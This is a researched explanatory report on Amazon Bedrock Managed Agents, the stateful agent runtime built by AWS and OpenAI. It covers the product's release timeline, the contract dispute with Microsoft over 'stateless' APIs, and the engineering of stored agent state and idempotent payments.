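# The Stateful Runtime Environment for AI Agents on Amazon Bedrock, Built by AWS and OpenAI

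## What Amazon and OpenAI announced, and what customers can use

Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI, is a cloud service for running AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model uses other software to work through a task with many steps. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, developed the service with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The service keeps an agent's working materials between steps, so a long task can pause and later resume from the same point.

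Amazon and OpenAI called the project the Stateful Runtime Environment when they announced it on 27 February 2026. They introduced the product name with a limited preview on 28 April and opened a public preview on 29 September. The service was still in public preview on 1 December 2026, according to OpenAI's (2026) post for re:Invent, AWS's annual conference. Customers can build with the service during this trial period, but the companies have not yet declared it "generally available", the industry's term for finished and open to everyone.

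Anyone searching for it will find some confusing names. OpenAI's December post uses the name "Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents for OpenAI". Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which appears in Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), is a different product that runs models from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

### The parts of the service

AWS customers rent computers, storage and databases in Amazon's data centres and use them over the internet. Each customer's resources sit in its AWS account, where its administrators control who can read or change them. Many companies already keep their business records on AWS. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in April 2026 that customers want their AI models to run close to that data.

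Amazon Bedrock is the AWS service that gives customers access to AI models. It offers OpenAI's models alongside those of Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Cohere and Amazon itself (Amazon, 2026). Customers use the same permissions, logging and billing for all of them.

Programs use a model through an API (application programming interface), an agreed format for sending requests to another program and getting answers back. For example, an accounting program can send the text of an invoice to a model on Bedrock, ask whether the total is right, and receive a few sentences in reply. Each request, together with its answer, is a model call.

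That is enough for a single question. Paying an invoice takes more, because the model has to compare it with records that nobody has pasted into the request. In an invented example, a company wants an agent to check supplier invoices and pay the correct ones. The first call contains about 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents. (A token is a short word or a piece of one, the unit in which models read text and companies charge for it.) The model outputs a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, such as an instruction to look up a certain purchase order. The model cannot open the database itself, so software outside the model does the lookup and puts the result into the next call. The model then requests the delivery note, then the contract price, and so on. The whole job takes 40 model calls, each of which adds about 2,000 tokens. After call 20, the agent has a payment ready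 to propose and must wait two days for a manager's approval.

An agent is a model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result until the task ends. *Agents API*, the documentation for OpenAI's own hosted agent service, uses "agent" slightly more narrowly to mean the setup (a model with its instructions and tools) and calls one persistent run of that setup a "session".

The harness is the software that runs the loop. It assembles the text for each call, carries out the tool calls and returns their results to the model. Bedrock Managed Agents uses the harness from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In an April interview with the technology and business newsletter Stratechery, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he no longer thinks of the harness and the model as entirely separable, and that when Codex does something impressive he can't always tell which of the two is responsible.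 OpenAI fits them to each other in the later stages of training and through the instructions it gives the model. It also sells the two together, and Altman agreed that it is in his interest to argue that they are hard to separate.

The harness is a program, and a runtime is the place where it runs, together with the other things a working agent needs. Jassy listed these on Amazon's next earnings call, in remarks Amazon also published: a secure place to run, memory, an identity so that the agent can act for a user, connections to tools and data, and a way to watch what the agent does. He was describing Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for agents that use any model. Bedrock Managed Agents is built on AgentCore, which supplies the computers these agents run on by default, according to AWS's product page, *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*.

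In the invoice example, the agent has accumulated 10,000 + 20 × 2,000 = 50,000 tokens of instructions, documents and results by the end of call 20, and then waits two days for the manager's reply. A stateless API retains nothing between requests, so the company's own software would have to store those tokens, record that the payment is proposed but not made, keep any half-filled spreadsheet, and restore it all when the manager replies. A stateful runtime takes over this storing and restoring.

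### What the companies promised in February

Most of the partnership announcement of 27 February concerns money, chips and distribution. OpenAI (2026) wrote that Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion at the start and $35 billion once certain conditions were met. OpenAI committed to use about 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, partly to meet demand for the new runtime. AWS also became the only outside cloud company to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform for managing teams of agents that is separate from the runtime.

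The announcement describes the runtime only briefly. It would let developers keep context, remember earlier work, use several software tools and data sources, and access computing resources. The companies expected to launch it "in the next few months".

OpenAI gave more detail the same day in a second post, OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Its central idea is a "working context" that goes along with the agent from step to step and has four parts:

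- memory and history, such as the purchase orders that the invoice agent has already read;
- the state of tools and of the workflow, such as the fact that a payment is waiting for approval;
- the agent's use of its environment, such as the files on its computer;
- identity and permission limits, such as a rule that the agent may propose a payment but not approve one.

OpenAI listed the four parts without explaining them, so the invoice details are illustrations. It named four intended uses: customer support that spans several systems, sales operations, internal IT automation, and finance processes with approvals and audits. The invoice agent falls under finance.

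The runtime would operate inside the customer's AWS environment, so their existing security rules and tools would continue to apply. OpenAI said it would be available "soon" and offered a contact form.

OpenAI presented the product as a way to save developers work. Many prototypes consist of one prompt, one answer and perhaps one tool call, it said, but real business processes have many steps, depend on earlier results and stop for approvals. With a stateless API, each development team has to work out how to store state, invoke tools, handle errors and resume a long task safely. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, made a similar point to Stratechery in April, saying that until then every customer had to do this integration alone.

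That seems a fair description of the work, but it doesn't show that a ready-made runtime does the work better than a competent team would. OpenAI's post included no measurements, price or technical description from which to judge. In its own version of the partnership announcement, Amazon listed the expected development of the runtime among the forward-looking statements that may turn out differently. There was a contractual reason to stress the word "stateful", since Microsoft then held the exclusive right to deliver ordinary API calls to OpenAI's models. Runtime's *AWS and OpenAI get stateful; ServiceNow goes to work* quoted Axios on this point.

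### From the announcement to a product

Two months later, on 28 April, the companies launched OpenAI's latest models, Codex, and Managed Agents on Bedrock. All three were in limited preview (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)*, 2026), so customers could not simply switch them on.

Neither that AWS notice nor OpenAI's (2026) launch post used the February name. The next day, Amazon's (2026) first-quarter results described Bedrock Managed Agents as "a Stateful Runtime Environment available on Amazon Bedrock" and repeated the February statement of purpose nearly word for word. The heads of both companies also identified Managed Agents as the runtime. Jassy did so on the earnings call, where he added that Amazon expects modern agent applications to be stateful. Altman spoke to Stratechery about building an agent "in the SRE", which the newsletter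 spelled out as Stateful Runtime Environment.

Garman said in the interview that engineers from both companies had built the product by combining components of AgentCore, which AWS already had, with OpenAI's models. Customers can still assemble an agent from the separate components, but Garman expects the vast majority to want an easier way. Altman said that OpenAI was offering the managed service exclusively with Amazon.

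The models and Codex then progressed towards general release faster than the agent service. In April, Quartz (2026) reported that all AWS customers should get them within weeks. *Codex on Amazon Bedrock Goes GA* (2026), an article on a blog about Codex, reports that they became generally available on 1 June, when accounts with Bedrock no longer had to apply for access. According to Amazon's log, the three GPT-5.6 models became generally available on Bedrock on 9 July, and GPT-6 Astra on 8 September.

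Work on Managed Agents was continuing as late as 23 September, when Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of AWS, described the joint harness for fully managed agents as an "ongoing engineering project", according to *AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With ‘Elastic Pricing’* (Haranas, 2026) in the trade publication CRN. Wood expected agents to run for "hours, days, weeks, years", which was a forecast about where the technology is going rather than a specification of the product.

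The public preview came six days after that article, on the day of DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference. OpenAI made more than 20 major announcements there, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and the agent service was a fairly small item among them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese-language rundown of the event, puts the launch of Bedrock Managed Agents with AWS on the same line as an update to OpenAI's own Agents API. It also lists the open-source release of the Codex harness, so outsiders can read the code for the loop at the centre of the service.

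AWS did not declare the service finished at its re:Invent conference in early December. The OpenAI news there concerned security. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) reported on 4 December that eligible customers had gained access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI was offering $25 million in AWS credits. OpenAI's own post from the conference announced no change to the status of Managed Agents, which had been the same since September.

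### What had arrived by December

The companies only loosely met their timeline of "the next few months." Customers whom AWS admitted to the limited preview waited two months for access, and everyone else waited seven. Nine months after the announcement, there was still no generally available version. Yet AWS and OpenAI promoted the service from the start as a way to deploy "production-ready" agents, and AWS's product page uses that phrase alongside the word "Preview" in its title. "Production-ready" refers to the quality of the agents a customer can build and "Preview" to the maturity of the service, but someone who has to run a payment process on it will care about both.

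In a smaller case, OpenAI announced a model on Bedrock before it was available. On 28 April OpenAI wrote that it was launching its models there, "including our best frontier model GPT‑5.5". Amazon's results a day later listed GPT-5.4 as available in limited preview and GPT-5.5 as "coming soon". GPT-5.5 was available by June and the delay did little harm, but it's a reason to check a feature's status in the AWS account before planning around a launch post.

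The working context is now available, at least as a set of product features. AWS describes agents that preserve context, coordinate specialised work and continue through long assignments, with a managed runtime that handles model calls, memory and skills (stored procedures for particular kinds of work). Permissions are also more clearly defined than they were in the spring. In April, Altman was unsure whether an agent should log in with an employee's account or have its own, and he suspected the right answer was something nobody had figured out yet. For AWS resources, each agent now gets its own AWS identity with defined permissions. An administrator can therefore let the invoice agent read the purchase orders without giving it access to everything the accounts department can open. AWS also said at the April launch that every agent logs each action, and an auditor of the payment would ask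 for that log first.

The promise about location is harder to assess because its wording has shifted. In February OpenAI wrote that the runtime operates inside the customer's own AWS environment. AWS's product page says in one place that the runtime is "within your environment", and in another that the runtime and the model calls remain "inside AWS". These are not quite the same, because data can stay in Amazon's data centres without staying in the part the customer controls. When Stratechery asked what OpenAI gets to see, Garman hedged, replying that the whole thing "kind of stays within your VPC" (a private network that a customer sets up within AWS).

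OpenAI's February post centres on reliability, meaning that tasks run dependably over a long time and keep their context and limits. There is little public evidence of this. The customers whom Amazon and AWS quote are enthusiastic about what the service could do. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the document-management company Box, said in April that the combination "will result in" agents that learn over time what works. Joe Inzerillo of Salesforce, on the product page, calls the service a "really exciting step forward" and describes what joint customers can build with it. Neither mentions a task that an agent completed, how often it failed, or what happened when it resumed after a pause. Altman hopes the collaboration will make possible products that developers cannot build today even with great effort, but no example has been published yet. A company with the invoice task could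 start building in December 2026, but it would have to find out for itself whether the agent still pays the right supplier the right amount after waiting two days for the manager.

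## Why OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made "stateless" a legal term

When Amazon and OpenAI announced the Stateful Runtime Environment in February 2026, AWS customers could not yet buy ordinary access to OpenAI's most capable models, even though agents rely on individual calls to a model. This was because Microsoft, whose Azure cloud competes with AWS, had a contract giving it the exclusive right to provide ordinary "stateless" calls to OpenAI's models. OpenAI believed that a service that stores an agent's work between calls fell outside that right.

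The companies also argued at length for the runtime on technical grounds in February. The contract explains the order of release, and probably also why "stateful" was in the name.

### What Microsoft's exclusive right covered

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). In January 2025 the two companies ended that general exclusivity but kept a narrower one for OpenAI's API. Amazon faced two more obstacles. Microsoft had the right of first refusal when OpenAI needed computing capacity, and OpenAI could not develop products jointly with other companies. In Amazon's filings on its investment, GeekWire found a reference to a May 2023 nondisclosure agreement between Amazon and OpenAI, so the two were apparently talking long before they could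 build anything together.

Microsoft gave up both restrictions in October 2025, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI wrote in its summary of the new terms that API products it developed with third parties would be exclusive to Azure, while "non-API products" could run on any cloud.

On 27 February 2026, the day of the Amazon announcement, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that nothing announced that day changed their October terms (OpenAI, 2026). But the statement described the exclusive right more narrowly, saying that Azure remained the only cloud provider of *stateless* APIs for OpenAI's models. Azure would also host any stateless API calls that resulted from the work with Amazon. Microsoft would continue to receive a share of revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud companies, including the one with Amazon.

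The October and February descriptions don't quite match, because an API can be stateful. A provider can store the conversation on its own servers, so that the caller sends only the newest message. If OpenAI had built such an API with Amazon, it would belong on Azure under the October wording because it is an API product, but not under the February wording, because it isn't stateless. Both texts are public summaries, and the contract itself may define these terms more precisely.

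### One session, 40 calls

The line between stateless and stateful is just as hard to draw inside a working agent. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation, but it reprocesses the whole conversation with each new question, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft considering suing OpenAI over Altman's recent deal with Amazon, report claims* explained.

The invoice agent works the same way. When the manager approves the payment, the harness gives the model the approval and everything accumulated so far, and the model produces its next output from that text. The software around the model stores the state, so each of the 40 calls could be considered stateless on its own. The company that owns the agent, however, sees a single task that ends with a paid invoice.

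The first argument for OpenAI's reading is that the customer buys a running agent and never sends a model call itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AWS deal may undermine Microsoft's Azure exclusivity rights*, AWS did not intend to sell model APIs directly and would offer development tools instead. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adopts this reading outright and treats a runtime environment as outside Microsoft's right. The October wording also lends it some support, because every product built on a language model, including ChatGPT, makes model calls internally. If those calls were enough to make something an API product, OpenAI's freedom to put non-API products on any cloud would have covered almost nothing.

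The opposite reading is that each of the 40 calls is still stateless, judged by what the computers do, and so belongs on Azure. The Decoder reported that the runtime would use models running entirely on AWS, not the versions that Microsoft hosts. All 40 calls would then reach an OpenAI model on Amazon's computers as a result of a collaboration with Amazon, and in February Microsoft and OpenAI had assigned stateless calls of that origin to Azure. It is hard to see which calls they meant if not these. A customer could also give the agent a single-step task, such as checking the total on one invoice, and get back roughly what an ordinary API call would have returned. Microsoft's exclusive right would not be worth much if a competitor could avoid it by storing a little text around each call.

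In Network World's *OpenAI's $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026), Info-Tech Research Group analyst Scott Bickley described an arrangement that might have satisfied both companies. Software sold through AWS could coordinate the work and send each call to a model hosted on Azure, and Microsoft would get paid for the usage. Bickley was talking about Frontier, OpenAI's product for managing many agents, but the runtime could have worked this way too. The invoice company would have had reason to dislike it, because every call would send its purchase orders and contract prices from AWS to Azure, and much of the runtime's appeal was running the model close to the data.

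OpenAI's reading of the published wording seems stronger for a long task like the invoice job and weaker for one-step requests, but no court ever had to rule on it.

### The dispute in March 2026

By early March, Amazon had given AWS sales and marketing staff talking points on how to describe the runtime, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon Prepared Internal Talking Points for Sales Teams to Navigate Sensitive Questions* (2026). Employees could tell customers that OpenAI's models powered the runtime or that the runtime integrated with them, but not that it "enables access to" them. Microsoft had the exclusive right to sell that access. The rule suggests that Amazon knew which claims were legally risky, but it doesn't establish whether the product itself was permitted.

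On 18 March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI over Frontier, which AWS had won the right to distribute. Press accounts described Frontier as using the new runtime on Bedrock, so the dispute was also about what counts as stateless.

*Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes a Microsoft spokesperson, who repeated that Azure was the exclusive provider of stateless OpenAI APIs and expressed confidence that OpenAI understood its "legal obligation". A person familiar with the company's position was blunter, telling the Financial Times, "We will sue them if they breach it." The newspaper also reported that Microsoft executives thought the Amazon plan was unworkable and would violate the spirit of the agreement, "if not the letter". That qualification suggests that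 Microsoft may not have been sure the contract's wording supported its case.

Three weeks earlier, Microsoft had endorsed a statement that described collaborations like the one between OpenAI and Amazon as "always contemplated". The two positions are compatible because Microsoft could accept that OpenAI would build products with Amazon and still object to where the models ran.

OpenAI maintained that the deal was consistent with its contract with Microsoft. According to Particle News, a person familiar with OpenAI's thinking told the Financial Times that the arrangement gave no backdoor access to the stateless models. Neither OpenAI nor Amazon immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment.

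Each side had reasons to settle. GeekWire found that Amazon would no longer have to invest its remaining $35 billion in OpenAI if the two companies' Joint Collaboration Agreement ended. Microsoft already faced scrutiny of its cloud licensing in the US, the UK and the EU, and a source suggested to the Financial Times that this might make it hesitate to sue. Bickley called OpenAI's approach an attempt to exploit a "loophole" and advised early adopters to be cautious, but expected the companies to negotiate a solution.

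### The agreement of 27 April

OpenAI wanted more than the loophole allowed. Its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote in an internal memo that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", and that for many of them this was Bedrock, according to Axios's *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). A stateful product could only partly solve this problem, because companies that wanted plain model calls on AWS would still have had to go elsewhere. The Information's *How Nadella and Altman Averted a Legal War Over AWS* (2026) reports that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, met several times that spring.

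On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that allowed it to serve all its products to customers on any cloud. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. What AWS could sell therefore no longer depended on whether calls were stateless or stateful.

In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share through 2030, at the same percentage but now with a cap on the total. Microsoft also remains the primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. AWS customers may therefore wait longer than Azure customers for new models.

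The next day AWS opened its limited preview of OpenAI's models, Codex and Managed Agents. Garman told Bloomberg Television that customers had asked for the models "for a really long time" (Bloomberg, *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity*, 2026). Directions on Microsoft (2026) thought the amendment seemed to officially approve what was already happening. That description fits the runtime, which the companies were already building, but it understates the change for ordinary calls to the frontier models, which AWS could not offer before.

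Those ordinary calls then became generally available before the product that the companies had intended to come first. OpenAI wrote in December that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's, but gave no figures.

### What "stateful" means for a customer now

The invoice company no longer needs a stateful service to use OpenAI's models on AWS. It can make ordinary calls through Bedrock and store the agent's state in its own software. For the GPT-5.6 models, Amazon (2026) matched OpenAI's own prices and let customers count their use of the models towards existing AWS spending commitments. The company could do the same work on Azure. In *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*, Fried (2026) reports that Google Cloud announced in October that it would sell the models too, with general availability planned within weeks, which put OpenAI on all three big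 American clouds.

The remaining choice is mostly about engineering. Either the company's software or Amazon's will store the agent's state and restore it after the manager replies. The choice still affects which cloud a customer can use, because OpenAI's exclusive arrangement with Amazon in April covered the managed service but not the models.

A company that chooses the managed service may also find it hard to leave. Bickley warned that a Frontier customer would have data stored in AWS and agents running through proprietary coordination software, a combination he called "quite sticky". The same concern applies to Managed Agents. The invoice company can move its ordinary model calls to another cloud along with the software it already controls, but to move a managed agent it has to rebuild whatever Amazon's service was doing for it.

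### Who may sell Frontier

Amazon has a separate exclusive right to distribute Frontier. OpenAI granted it to AWS in February, and it shuts out other cloud companies but leaves OpenAI free to sell Frontier itself. Frontier gives a company's agents shared context and common controls. A company with one invoice agent has little use for these, but one with dozens of agents across accounts, purchasing and customer support might want them. In March, Frontier was in limited preview with a small group of AI companies, including Harvey and Sierra.

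Accounts differ on where Frontier would run for customers who buy it from Amazon. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote in their joint statement that Frontier would continue to be hosted on Azure, and GeekWire concluded that AWS would sell a product running on Microsoft's infrastructure. Axios first reported much the same, then corrected *Amazon's OpenAI deal aims to leapfrog Microsoft* (2026) to say that Bedrock runs the model for customers who buy from Amazon, and Azure serves those who buy from OpenAI. Both accounts could be true if the application runs on Azure and sends its model calls to Bedrock, but that is a guess. Since April the Microsoft agreement has allowed either arrangement, so a buyer who cares where its data goes should get AWS to confirm the location in writing.

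AWS's exclusive right probably still holds. The April amendment removed Microsoft's restrictions on OpenAI but did not release OpenAI from its promise to Amazon. The Google Cloud deal doesn't appear to conflict with that promise either. OpenAI announced that Codex and its "frontier models" were coming to Google Cloud, where the lowercase "frontier" appears to describe the models rather than name the Frontier product. Fried's account of the deal also covers the models and coding tools without mentioning Frontier. *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive ‘Scale’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also put offers on the online marketplaces of AWS, Google Cloud and Oracle during 2026, but OpenAI can sell ChatGPT or model access there and still reserve Frontier for AWS. Amazon left the Joint Collaboration Agreement out of its public filings, so outsiders cannot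 check there how long the exclusivity lasts or what would end it.

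## Deciding whether a task needs stored state

The choice between ordinary model calls and the managed service depends on what the agent must keep between steps and what goes wrong if some of it is lost.

### The agent loop, step by step

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes the loop that Codex runs. After each tool call, the harness adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This continues until the model produces a message instead of another tool call.

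Over a stateless API, the company's own application does the harness's job. The invoice agent would then work like this:

1. The application sends the instructions, the invoice and a list of the available tools, about 10,000 tokens in all.
2. The model outputs a tool call to look up the purchase order.
3. The application queries the purchasing database and appends the tool call and its result to the text, which adds 2,000 tokens.
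4. The application sends everything again, now 12,000 tokens. The model requests the delivery note, and the cycle repeats.
5. Call 20 ends with a proposed payment. The application saves the 50,000 tokens accumulated so far, notifies the manager and stops making calls.
6. Two days later the manager approves. The application loads the saved text, adds the approval and sends call 21.
7. The agent checks for late changes, such as a credit note from the supplier. In call 30 the model outputs the payment request, and the application sends the payment to the bank.
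8. The last ten calls update the ledger and notify the supplier. Call 40 produces a message with no tool call, and the loop ends.

Call 40 sends 88,000 tokens, of which only the last 2,000 are new.

The model retains no information between calls, whether the company's own application or a managed runtime sends them. In its guide to managing conversations, OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". Providers temporarily store some of their calculations and reuse them when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. This saves time and money but gives the model no extra information.

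### What a developer has to build

OpenAI's February announcement named four kinds of state. Without a stateful runtime, the developer has to take care of all of them.

Memory and history are mostly text, but storing them is harder than it looks because the application has to save every item in order, including some that it can't read. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, return that reasoning in encrypted form, and OpenAI tells developers who manage their own history to send it all back. An application that saves only the visible messages loses part of the earlier work. If it saves nothing, call 21 contains only the word "approved", without the invoice, and the model has to start again or guess.

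Some memory should also outlast the task, such as the fact that one supplier always bills freight separately. Amazon's April list of what production agents need includes memory that persists across sessions. This memory requires a separate store and a way to correct mistakes, since one false memory can cause errors in many later invoices.

Tool and workflow state records how far the task has got. Much of this is in the history, but not in a form that a program can rely on. According to OpenAI's *Functions*, a guide to connecting an agent to a company's own code, a tool call in the history may or may not still be waiting for a result, so developers have to check a separate list of pending actions. The invoice application needs something similar, perhaps a database row for each invoice with a status such as "awaiting approval" or "paid". Otherwise, if a manager's "yes" arrives while 200 invoices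 are waiting, the software can't match it to an invoice. Two copies of the program might also try to pay the same approved invoice.

The environment is the computer the agent works on, including its files, installed programs and anything still running. If the invoice agent compares prices in a spreadsheet, the developer has to copy the file to permanent storage before the two-day wait and set up the machine again afterwards. If the file isn't copied, the history will still refer to a finished spreadsheet that no longer exists, and the problem may go unnoticed until a command fails.

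Many agents don't need a computer of their own, though. OpenAI's *Architecture* describes a setting with no environment for agents that only answer questions or use outside services. An agent that queries databases and pays invoices through the company's own functions could work this way, and its developer would have one less kind of state to manage.

Identity and permissions consist partly of text and partly of enforcement, and it is easy to build only the text. Codex, for example, gives the model a description of which folders it may write to and when it must ask the user. Bolin pointed out that these restrictions cover only Codex's own command-line tool, and other tools have to enforce their own limits. The invoice developer has to give the agent a login that cannot approve payments and record which manager approved what amount for which supplier. Otherwise, the software might resume after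 two days under an administrator's login, or treat approval of one amount as approval of another.

Developers don't have to write all of this from scratch. AWS offers a storage service in which an application creates a session and saves a checkpoint of text and images after each step, according to AWS's *Store conversation history and context in a session*. AWS also supplies a connector for LangGraph, an open-source framework for building agents. OpenAI's February description of teams working out for themselves how to store state was therefore a little too pessimistic, at least for history and workflow. But a checkpoint of text and images does not preserve a half-finished program or prevent a payment to the wrong supplier.

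### Three levels of stored state

The invoice agent described above remembers and acts over a stateless API, because the application resends everything. It therefore doesn't fit the distinction VentureBeat drew when the companies announced the runtime. VentureBeat wrote that the choice between Azure and AWS depended on whether readers' AI needed to "think" (stateless) or to "remember and act" (stateful). Resending everything is the lowest of three levels, and the difference between stateless and stateful is already less clear at the next one.

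At the second level, the server stores the conversation. The Responses API, OpenAI's interface for requests to a model, gives each response an ID. The caller sends this ID in the `previous_response_id` field with any new input, and the server restores the earlier text. After the manager approves the invoice, the application could send the approval and the ID from call 20 instead of 50,000 tokens. The model still has to process the earlier tokens, and OpenAI still bills for them.

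AWS added the Responses API to Bedrock in early December 2025, almost three months before the companies announced the Stateful Runtime Environment in February 2026. *Amazon Bedrock now supports Responses API from OpenAI* (2025) advertised "stateful conversation management", although OpenAI's frontier models were not yet on Bedrock. An older AWS product, Amazon Bedrock Agents, also kept some state by managing an agent's conversation under a session ID. It launched in November 2023 and closed to new customers in July 2026, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*.

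AWS stores the conversation on Bedrock. Requests do not pass through OpenAI's own Responses API, according to OpenAI's *Responses API support on Amazon Bedrock*. AWS deletes each response after 30 days by default, according to AWS's *Responses API*. A task can therefore wait two days for a manager to approve a payment, but after five weeks the stored response would be gone. The developer can turn storage off for any request, but the application then has to resend the history itself.

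At this level, the server stores only the conversation, so the application still has to run the company's tools and keep its files. In its comparison of the two versions, OpenAI lists its shell tool, which lets a model run commands on a computer, as unavailable through Bedrock's Responses API. The spreadsheet may be lost even if the server has a full record of how the agent filled it in.

A managed session, the third level, stores more, but the bigger change is that the provider runs the loop. At the lower levels, the customer's program makes every call, so the agent stops when that program stops. In a managed session, the provider's harness makes the calls, so the agent can keep working after the customer's connection drops, though it still has to wait for any result it needs from the customer's code.

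OpenAI's Agents API uses the same Codex harness as Bedrock Managed Agents, so their sessions probably contain similar things, although the details on AWS may differ. OpenAI says an Agents API session includes the agent's configuration, conversation and saved work. The harness summarises older material when a session gets too long for the model, and *Introducing the Agents API* (OpenAI, 2026) describes infrastructure meant to keep agents running for days.

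Some parts of a managed session last longer than others. In OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, which are isolated computers for agents, files survive from one task to the next as long as the sandbox exists. The service sends regular signals to keep a connected sandbox alive, but OpenAI says it can delete the sandbox after an hour without these signals or any other activity. Files in a special output folder are safer because the service saves permanent copies when the agent finishes a round of work. A developer who expects a two-day wait should therefore have the agent put the spreadsheet in that folder before the wait begins.

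The table shows who looks after each kind of state at each level.

| | Caller resends everything | Server stores the conversation | Managed session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and history | Customer | Provider, for 30 days by default on Bedrock | Provider |
| Tool and workflow state | Customer | Customer | Provider tracks pending tool calls; customer records business facts such as "paid" |
| Environment | Customer | Customer | Provider, unless the customer supplies the computer |
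| Identity and permissions | Customer | Customer | Customer sets the limits; on Bedrock, AWS gives each agent its own identity |
| Running the loop | Customer | Customer | Provider |

Even the Codex harness has used stateless calls. In January 2026, it resent the full history with every request and avoided `previous_response_id`. The main reasons Bolin gave were to keep every request stateless and to support customers who don't allow OpenAI to retain their data.

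By April, most of Codex's traffic had moved to lasting connections on which the server keeps the earlier conversation in memory until the connection closes. Yu and Nathan (2026), in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, reported that this change, together with other improvements, made agent loops 40% faster. Codex users might have noticed the speed, but the agent's ability to resume the previous day's work did not change. Calling the Bedrock service "stateful" describes well what the customer no longer has to store, but reveals very little about how the calls work.

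### A crash just after the payment

Stored state is most useful when something fails, but it can't solve every problem a failure causes. Suppose the model requests the payment in call 30, the company's payment function sends it to the bank, and the bank pays the supplier. The computer running the function then crashes before saving the bank's confirmation.

When the computer restarts after the crash, the stored state is intact. It includes the manager's approval of the invoice and the model's payment request, but no result. The record would look the same whether the crash came before or after the request reached the bank, so the software may pay twice if it tries again, or leave the supplier unpaid if it doesn't.

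Changing when the function records the payment doesn't help, because the company's database and the bank are separate systems and no single operation updates both. If the function records "paid" before it contacts the bank, a crash in between leaves an unpaid invoice marked as paid. If it records the payment afterwards, a crash can still leave a paid invoice marked as unpaid.

A managed session has the same gap. OpenAI tells developers to retrieve the session after a restart and look for pending actions. The payment is still listed as pending because the session never received a result, so a simple program would run it again. For any function that changes something in the outside world, OpenAI sensibly advises developers to store the results durably and to check what happened before rerunning a function that might already have succeeded, but the customer has to write the code to do this.

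The same thing can happen without a crash if the bank's reply takes too long. *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Never Sent* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that a timeout leaves the outcome unknown, but an agent that retries is treating it as a failure. Looking up a purchase order twice does no harm, but a second transfer moves money again. The article adds that no system can guarantee to deliver a message exactly once, so working systems send it at least once, to a receiver that can recognise duplicates.

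The receiver recognises them by a unique request key, which engineers call an idempotency key. (An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.) For the invoice, it works as follows:

1. Before the first attempt, the application creates a key for this payment and saves it with the invoice.
2. The application sends the key with the payment request. The bank makes the payment and stores the key with the result.
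3. After the crash, the application sends the same request with the same key.
4. If the bank already has the key, it returns the original result and moves no money. If it doesn't, it makes the payment now.

The retry is correct in both cases, so the application doesn't have to determine which one occurred. But this works only if the bank supports such keys and keeps them for longer than the application might take to retry. If the bank doesn't support them, the application should search the bank's records for the payment before retrying. Finding no record is weak evidence that the payment failed, since the bank may still be processing the first request. In that case, I would want a person to check before the software sends anything again.

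The key also has to stay the same on every attempt. *Idempotency is a must-have for reliable AI agent operations*, on arpitbhayani.me, recommends deriving it from what the agent is trying to accomplish and creating it once, before any retries. If the application instead generated the key from the current time on each attempt, every retry would look like a new payment.

The model might request the same payment again in call 35, perhaps because the ledger doesn't show it yet, a problem that ordinary payment software mostly avoids. The repeated request has a new tool call ID, so a key based on the call ID wouldn't block the second payment. tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026) describes a remedy in which software compares each proposed action with recent ones and catches those that are very similar in meaning.

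That seems a poor fit for invoices, because two monthly bills from one supplier may differ only in their number and date. A key made from the supplier and the invoice number would block the repeated payment and still allow next month's bill. If the company pays in instalments, the key also needs the instalment number. The key should leave out free text, because the model may word it differently the second time.

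The Agents API has its own key for each message an application sends to a session. OpenAI tells developers to save the key before sending the message and reuse it for any retry, so that a retried approval isn't treated as a second approval. The bank never receives this key, so the payment still needs a separate one.

### A test for a new task

A team can start by asking what would happen if the computer running the agent failed halfway through. If the agent could restart the task without causing harm or losing much work, the task probably doesn't need stored state.

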